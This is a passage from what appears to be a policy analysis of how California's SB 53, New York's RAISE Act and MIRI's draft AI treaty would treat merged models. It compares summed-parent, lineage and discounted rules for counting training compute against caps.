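The firm would probably have no duties under SB 53 in either case. The law imposes its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, about the threshold amount of compute to train it. The German firm used 3 × 10^11 operations and trained nothing. A model could therefore count as a frontier model in California even though no one counts as its frontier developer.

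Even a company with billions in revenue would fall outside SB 53, for the same reason as the German firm, if it only averaged other developers' models. Revenue affects which duties a frontier developer has. The most demanding ones, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

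California's legislators stated in the law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. It could propose that whoever publishes a merged model counts as its developer, however much compute they used themselves.

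New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's compute count, definition of a frontier developer and revenue limit almost word for word. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

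New York adds a definition of "person" that includes a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", while SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include the word. If the four companies had agreed to train and merge their models, New York could treat them as one developer and add up the compute they had used. Someone would have to prove the agreement, as with the common-purpose test for distributed training.

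Large frontier developers must also register with the state, which opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The Act adds a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without registering. It does not define "large frontier model", so it is doubtful that the penalty could apply to a small firm that publishes a merged model.

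The first version of New York's law, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), came closer to addressing merges. It required large developers to describe how they would test whether a model could be modified, combined with other software, or used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The developer of a very large parent model would therefore have had to consider merging before releasing it. The replacement dropped this requirement and the first version's coverage of expensive distilled models, so neither state's law now has a special rule for distillation.

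Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which takes effect in 2027.

### Placing duties on the firm, the parents' developers or both

The best argument for placing duties on the German firm is that only it knew which models it would combine, and it had the merged model first. It could have tested the model and decided not to publish it. The European Commission makes a similar argument about large modifications, saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change a model's systemic risk.

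A firm that can merge models cheaply may not be able to evaluate them well. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and money, and the firm may not know what data the original models were trained on. If the law imposes full systemic-risk duties on every such firm, some will stop publishing merges and others will probably ignore the law.

The parent models' developers have more expertise and better records than whoever merged the models. They also chose to release the weights, which nobody can reverse. The Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market, but that doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. A licence gives the developer some control, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) expects original providers to consider adding terms about modifications. Under the EU guidelines,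 an open-source licence may include reasonable safety restrictions. But a licence that forbids modification no longer counts as open-source, and any licence is difficult to enforce against an anonymous uploader abroad.

Developers who publish a popular model should expect people to merge it, but particular merges are harder to predict. The roughly 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face alone make around 11 billion possible pairs, although many of these combine models of different sizes, which couldn't be averaged. A developer can't test every pair, but it can test a few likely merges, such as its chat model with its own base model, to see whether the safety training survives.

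The first version of New York's Act had a useful standard for harm caused by someone else. It held the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer that skipped the obvious tests might be responsible under this standard, while one whose model was merged in an unusual combination years later probably wouldn't be. The current Act only preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

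Holding the developers of the parent models liable for every model derived from their work would damage open publication the most. They would face unlimited risk from strangers' decisions, and many would offer their models only through a paid service. This would reduce dangerous merges, but it would also take models away from universities and independent safety researchers. Exempting these developers entirely, however, would let them publish a model just under a threshold without considering what others might easily make from it.

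Dividing duties by what each side knows would work better than making either side solely responsible. The parent models' developers would publish their models' compute and lineage, test the likely kinds of merge and report the results. The merging firm would declare the parent models, test the merged model, and notify the regulator if its total compute passed the threshold. That total should include the parents' compute, because the firm's own computing would almost never pass the threshold.

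### When the merge happens in another country

Suppose a treaty caps models, including merged ones, at 10^25 FLOP. The American, Chinese and French governments each allowed the release of a model below the cap, and the German firm then merged those models into one above it. Germany has the most direct responsibility, because it can order the firm to take the model down. The other governments' obligations are less clear.

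General international law gives only a rough answer. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. By analogy, a government that learns that a published model is hazardous, or that someone plans to use it in a prohibited merge, should warn other countries. The analogy is imperfect because the mines were in Albania's waters, while downloaded weights are outside the releasing government's control.

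States also have a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause serious harm abroad. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this duty in detail in 2001, but only for harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences", such as pollution. Publishing model weights doesn't fit that description well. A treaty on AI would therefore have to state what a government must do before it allows a release.

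At a minimum, the releasing governments should make their developers keep training records and share them with the country where a merge takes place. Germany can't calculate the merged model's total training compute without the American, Chinese and French figures. A government that provided those figures promptly, and had required reasonable tests before release, would have done most of what one could fairly expect. Holding it responsible for the merge itself would make it answerable for a firm it has no power over.

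Members have the strongest reason to do more when the merge happens in a country outside the treaty, because none of them could order the firm to stop. Their last chance to prevent the merge would have been before the parent models were released. Members might therefore require approval to publish weights at a lower level of compute than they allow for private training. This would hinder open research, and the evidence that merging recovers only part of the parents' compute is a reason not to set the level very low. The requirement would be easier to justify for models just below the cap, since merging one with a single moderately trained relative could put the result over it.

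## A draft treaty with a training cap, and four ways to count a merged model

Unlike the treaty in the last example, which capped models, the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, and has since amended, caps training runs. On the most natural reading of its text, two developers could each train a model just under the cap and someone else could average the two models without anyone breaking the treaty.

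### Limits on each run

According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. MIRI estimates that a run at the 10^24 cap would cost around a million dollars. Some strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, used more compute than the cap allows. MIRI calls these limits its best guess, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

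The draft treaty defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether it works by gradients or by some other way of searching or learning. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as pre-training, and so do some large searches over training settings. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same wording. Post-training means any run after a model's pre-training, plus all training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. In their notes, the drafters say they intend the 10^23 limit for those older models, but the definition also covers new ones, which matters a good deal for merging.

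The articles that define and apply these limits have no equivalent of the EU's word "cumulative". Each limit applies to one training run, with no rule for adding up the runs in a model's history. California's vetoed SB 1047 also had a separate limit for later training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have become a new covered model under that bill.

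### Is merging a training run?

Plain averaging applies one fixed formula to every weight, without using data or checking whether the result is good, so it doesn't optimize anything. *M-Loss* (2026) contrasts this with a method that learns how large a share each parent should have. That method merges the parents repeatedly and adjusts the shares according to how uncertain the merged model's predictions are. This search sets the model's parameters, so it fits the definition of a training run. Sakana AI's evolutionary search and training a router also fit. Cohere's trial of many averaging weights by hand is a borderline case.

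Whether a merge fits the definition makes little difference in practice, because the limits apply only to the run's own compute. Even the joint phase of the main Branch-Train-MiX model used only 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the monitoring level.

Counting merging as a training run wouldn't solve the problem either, because averaging models takes too few operations to reach any limit. The treaty also needs a rule for how much of the parent models' compute to count toward the merged model's total.

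### Clauses that apply to the parents

The draft treaty controls the parents more tightly. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts. The developer has to show them all the code and data, and the treaty's technical body can ask for the finished model. Developers could hardly train a large parent on unmonitored chips. By MIRI's calculation, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that may go unmonitored, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a parent trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would take 657 days.

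Inspectors should therefore know about both parent models before either is trained. They can ask which weights each developer is starting from, demand changes, or refuse approval. But the draft treaty contains no standard for refusing a lawful run because someone might later merge the result.

Under the draft, runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, which the earlier version didn't have. The technical body could leave DiLoCo off the list, or FlexOlmo's method of training each expert beside a frozen partner. It couldn't use the list to stop plain averaging, and ordinary fine-tunes of one base model need no special technique to average well. The draft also restricts research on decentralized training and on methods designed to evade the compute limits. That could slow the development of better merging methods, but it wouldn't stop people from using existing ones.

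Another clause treats chips as a single cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced an amendment to this definition, under which a cluster needs monitoring if either its speed or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The clause covers DiLoCo, whose copies exchange weights throughout training, but it doesn't fit parent models that are trained separately and exchange nothing until the end. It also determines only which chips inspectors must monitor, not which runs they should add together.

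The post-training limit may restrict merging the most. Parent models generally need a shared ancestor for their weights to average well. If that ancestor has finished pre-training, the draft counts any further training of its descendants as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP per run. If the limit applies only to models older than the treaty, as the drafters' notes suggest, each parent trained from a newer ancestor could add several times as much. The drafters should specify which models the limit covers.

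### Treaties that cap systems

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would instead prohibit developing, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, measured by "the compute required to develop" them. Because the limit applies to the finished system, counting the parent models' compute is more natural. Someone who possessed a merged model above the limit would break the rule even if they had never trained anything.

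However, "required" could mean either the compute that developers used or the least that would have been enough. Averaging two unrelated models probably produces a useless model, for which the first figure is enormous and the second is close to zero.

Koopmanschap and Barten also list a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues to require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little compute they take. A successful merge would seem to need a licence, but someone would have to test the merged model to find out. That proposal and one other also cap the number of operations a cluster can perform per second. These caps constrain training but not merging, which a slow computer can do.

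### Four counts of the same merge

Suppose two developers each train a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Each model takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, and someone then averages the two. The table shows the merged model's total under four counting rules, first with no shared ancestor and then with each of two possible shared ancestors. Each developer adds 3 × 10^23 FLOP to the smaller ancestor, which is allowed only if the post-training limit doesn't apply to new models.

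| Counting rule | No shared ancestor | Ancestor of 6 × 10^23 | Ancestor of 8.5 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run alone (largest run) | 9 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| Summed-parent rule | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Lineage count | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| Lineage count with a discount for 50% recovery | 1.35 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^24 | 9.25 × 10^23 |

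The rule in the current draft is to count each training run alone, which allows all three merges. This rule is easy to apply because inspectors need only the reports that developers already file, and it never prohibits a harmless merge. But it doesn't limit the number of parent models, so merging twenty parents of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each would be as lawful as merging two.

The summed-parent rule prohibits all three merges. To apply it, an inspector has to know which models are the parents and how much compute each took to train, but not how they are related. The rule is clearly wrong about the merge with the larger ancestor, because it counts the ancestor's training twice. All the training behind that merged model comes to 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have been lawful in a single run. Repeated merging, as in community merges, makes the double counting worse.

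A lineage count allows that merge and prohibits the other two. For two parents of 9 × 10^23 FLOP with an ancestor that took A, the total is

C = 1.8 × 10^24 − A

This is within the cap if A is at least 8 × 10^23 FLOP. When A is exactly that size, each developer has added 10^23 FLOP, which is the post-training limit. For two parents this large, each finished in one further run, a strict reading of the post-training limit therefore gives the same answer as a lineage count. The answers differ with more parents. If five developers each add 10^23 FLOP to an ancestor of 8 × 10^23, every run is within its limit, but the merged model's lineage total is 1.3 × 10^24, which is over the cap.

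To apply the lineage count, an inspector needs to know how much compute went into every step of the merged model's ancestry. For models trained under the treaty, the technical body would already have most of these figures. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report, but ten of them together add less than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This could confirm the parents' totals but could not reveal the merge, which takes almost no chip time, so the inspector would still depend on declarations and tests for common descent.

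The main flaw in the lineage count is that a bad merge gets the same total as a good one. A model made by averaging two unrelated models is counted at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP even if it can't produce a coherent sentence.

### Discounting for what a merge recovers

A discount would correct that error by counting the additional compute only to the extent that it improved the merged model:

C_discounted = C_best + r × (C_lineage − C_best)

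C_best is the compute used to train the best parent, and r is the share recovered. r is 0 if the merged model is no better than that parent, and 1 if it matches a single model trained with the full lineage total.

For parents this close to the cap, the discount rarely changes the result. The merged model exceeds the cap once r passes 11% if the parents share no ancestor, or 33% if they share the smaller one. The discount matters much more when there are many small parents. Ten unrelated parents of 2 × 10^23 FLOP have a lineage total of 2 × 10^24, but with 20% recovery the discounted total is 5.6 × 10^23.

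Measuring r is difficult because an inspector would have to work out how much compute a single model needs to match the merged one. The obvious comparison for the merge without a shared ancestor is a model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty prohibits unless the technical body grants an exception. The inspector could instead extrapolate from smaller models. MIRI thinks such predictions might become reliable if a halt had largely stopped progress in algorithms and data.

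Even then, small measurement errors would matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A 1% error in loss corresponds to about a 23% error in compute, according to the fit for ordinary training that Charles and colleagues reported in their DiLoCo experiments.

Recovery also depends on the test. Quek and colleagues' best merge kept about half of the pooled model's improvement with one larger model and under a third with another. Those are shares of a test score, not of compute, but a discount would face the same problem. Developers would also have a reason to make their merges look weak, and a little router training afterward could bring out capability that the test had missed.

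### Lowering the cap instead

A treaty could avoid counting merges by setting a lower cap for every run. Under a cap of 10^23 FLOP, a merged model would need ten unrelated parents to reach a total of 10^24. But a lower cap is harder to enforce. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s take about 12 days to perform 10^24 operations, and 100 H100s can perform 10^23 in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually identify a facility with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, unless someone is hiding it. They judge it infeasible to identify a facility with 100, which fit in a 12-metre container. A rule for counting merges would apply mainly to models from facilities that inspectors can already see.

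### Models that already exceed the cap

By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had openly released many of them. The drafters don't think a treaty could stop people from using these models, so they aim only to prevent large modifications. Miotti's earlier ban on possession would apply to every downloaded copy.

Under the current draft, anyone could merge these older models without restriction. The other three counting rules would prohibit every such merge, because at least one parent is already over the cap. A discount wouldn't change this, since it starts from the best parent's full compute.

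*Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes merging two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and R1, that share pre-training of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In one experiment, the researchers merged only the blocks of weights that differed by more than a set amount and used V3-0324's weights everywhere else. Performance stayed stable as they raised that amount, even when they merged only the most divergent expert layers. A summed-parent rule or a lineage count fits such merges poorly because it would include all of R1's compute, however little of R1 the merged model contained.

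A better rule would set the older models' compute at zero and apply a lineage count to training done after the treaty takes effect, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. Quek and colleagues similarly add up the two fine-tunes and leave out the base model. If two developers each added 9 × 10^22 FLOP to an older model, both versions would be lawful, but a merge of the two would total 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the limit.

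Epoch AI gives an example of why later training needs a limit. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. It used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model and six times the draft's limit. If developers could divide such training among several parents and merge the results, the limit would be weaker than it looks, by an amount that depends on how well the merge worked.

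Merging two older models without new training would remain lawful under this version of the rule. The merged model should usually be no more dangerous than the originals, but a mixture-of-experts assembled from them might be an exception, and it can't be identified from compute totals.

### Testing the merged model

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly. It chose to limit compute instead because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Capability limits have the same problem with merging, since a person could make a dangerous merged model in minutes and test it only afterwards, if at all.

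But merging also gives inspectors an opportunity that ordinary training doesn't, because the parent models exist before the merge. The technical body can obtain the finished model from any run above 10^22 FLOP, so it could average related parents itself and test the results before their developers publish the weights. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, but tests for common descent would show which pairs are worth merging. The draft would need a new clause for this, because it allows the technical body to test new models to update the compute limits, as MIRI explains, but doesn't provide for approving or banning a particular merge.

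Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, which could confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. But changing the parents' shares produces new weights, so a pass would apply to only one exact merge. They also warn that the science of evaluations is still young. Testers may not bring out everything a model can do, and scores may not carry over to real use.

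For these reasons, a test is safer as a supplement to counting than as a replacement for it. A bad result should be enough to prohibit a merged model below the cap, but a good result shouldn't exempt one above it. The EU can more safely let providers argue that a model above its threshold is harmless, because a mistake there means that a model escapes safety duties, whereas a mistake under this treaty could mean that a prohibited model exists.

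### Should a treaty add up the parents' compute?

The case for inclusive counting is that developers will tend to use whatever a rule leaves out. Epoch AI points to several omissions in existing rules, including the training of teacher models and, under President Biden's order, the generation of synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. MIRI was worried enough about gaps that it amended its definition of a chip cluster, even though the original wording already prohibited unmonitored distributed training. This argument is strong when a treaty's drafters believe a single violation could be catastrophic.

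It supports counting the parents' compute, but not counting the same compute twice. Epoch AI warns that a plain sum is an imperfect guide to capability, and it is a worse guide for merges because extra parents bring diminishing returns.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a compute threshold should be only a first filter. If it is, overcounting does little harm, and the summed-parent rule is attractive because it doesn't require tracing the model's ancestry. But the draft treaty bans runs outright at 10^24 FLOP. A treaty could require developers to report a merge when the summed total passes the cap and prohibit it only when the lineage total does. According to the article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, so a treaty has to spell out its counting rule.

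Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are failing anyway, so it hardly matters how they treat merging. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If regulators raise the threshold to spare those companies, more efficient training lets increasingly capable models stay below it. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks.

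By MIRI's own figures, this effect could be larger than that of merging. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and it suggested in a December 2025 post that the true rate might be sixtyfold. Merging two equal, unrelated parents at most doubles the compute behind a model. Even with perfect recovery, that equals about seven and a half months of progress at the slower rate and two months at the faster one.

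However, the draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. The better those restrictions work, the longer a compute cap remains useful and the more a gap for merged models matters. The gap also matters more when a merged model has more parents. Ten equal parents with perfect recovery would be worth about two years of progress at the slower rate, though no experiment has come close to that.

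The lineage count is the best of the four rules for a treaty that bans training above a cap. It includes all the training behind a model and counts each operation only once. It will prohibit some merged models that are too weak to be dangerous, but people could still use the parent models separately, so the loss is small. Adopting it might not require a formal amendment, because the technical body can update most of the draft's definitions itself unless the United States or China objects.
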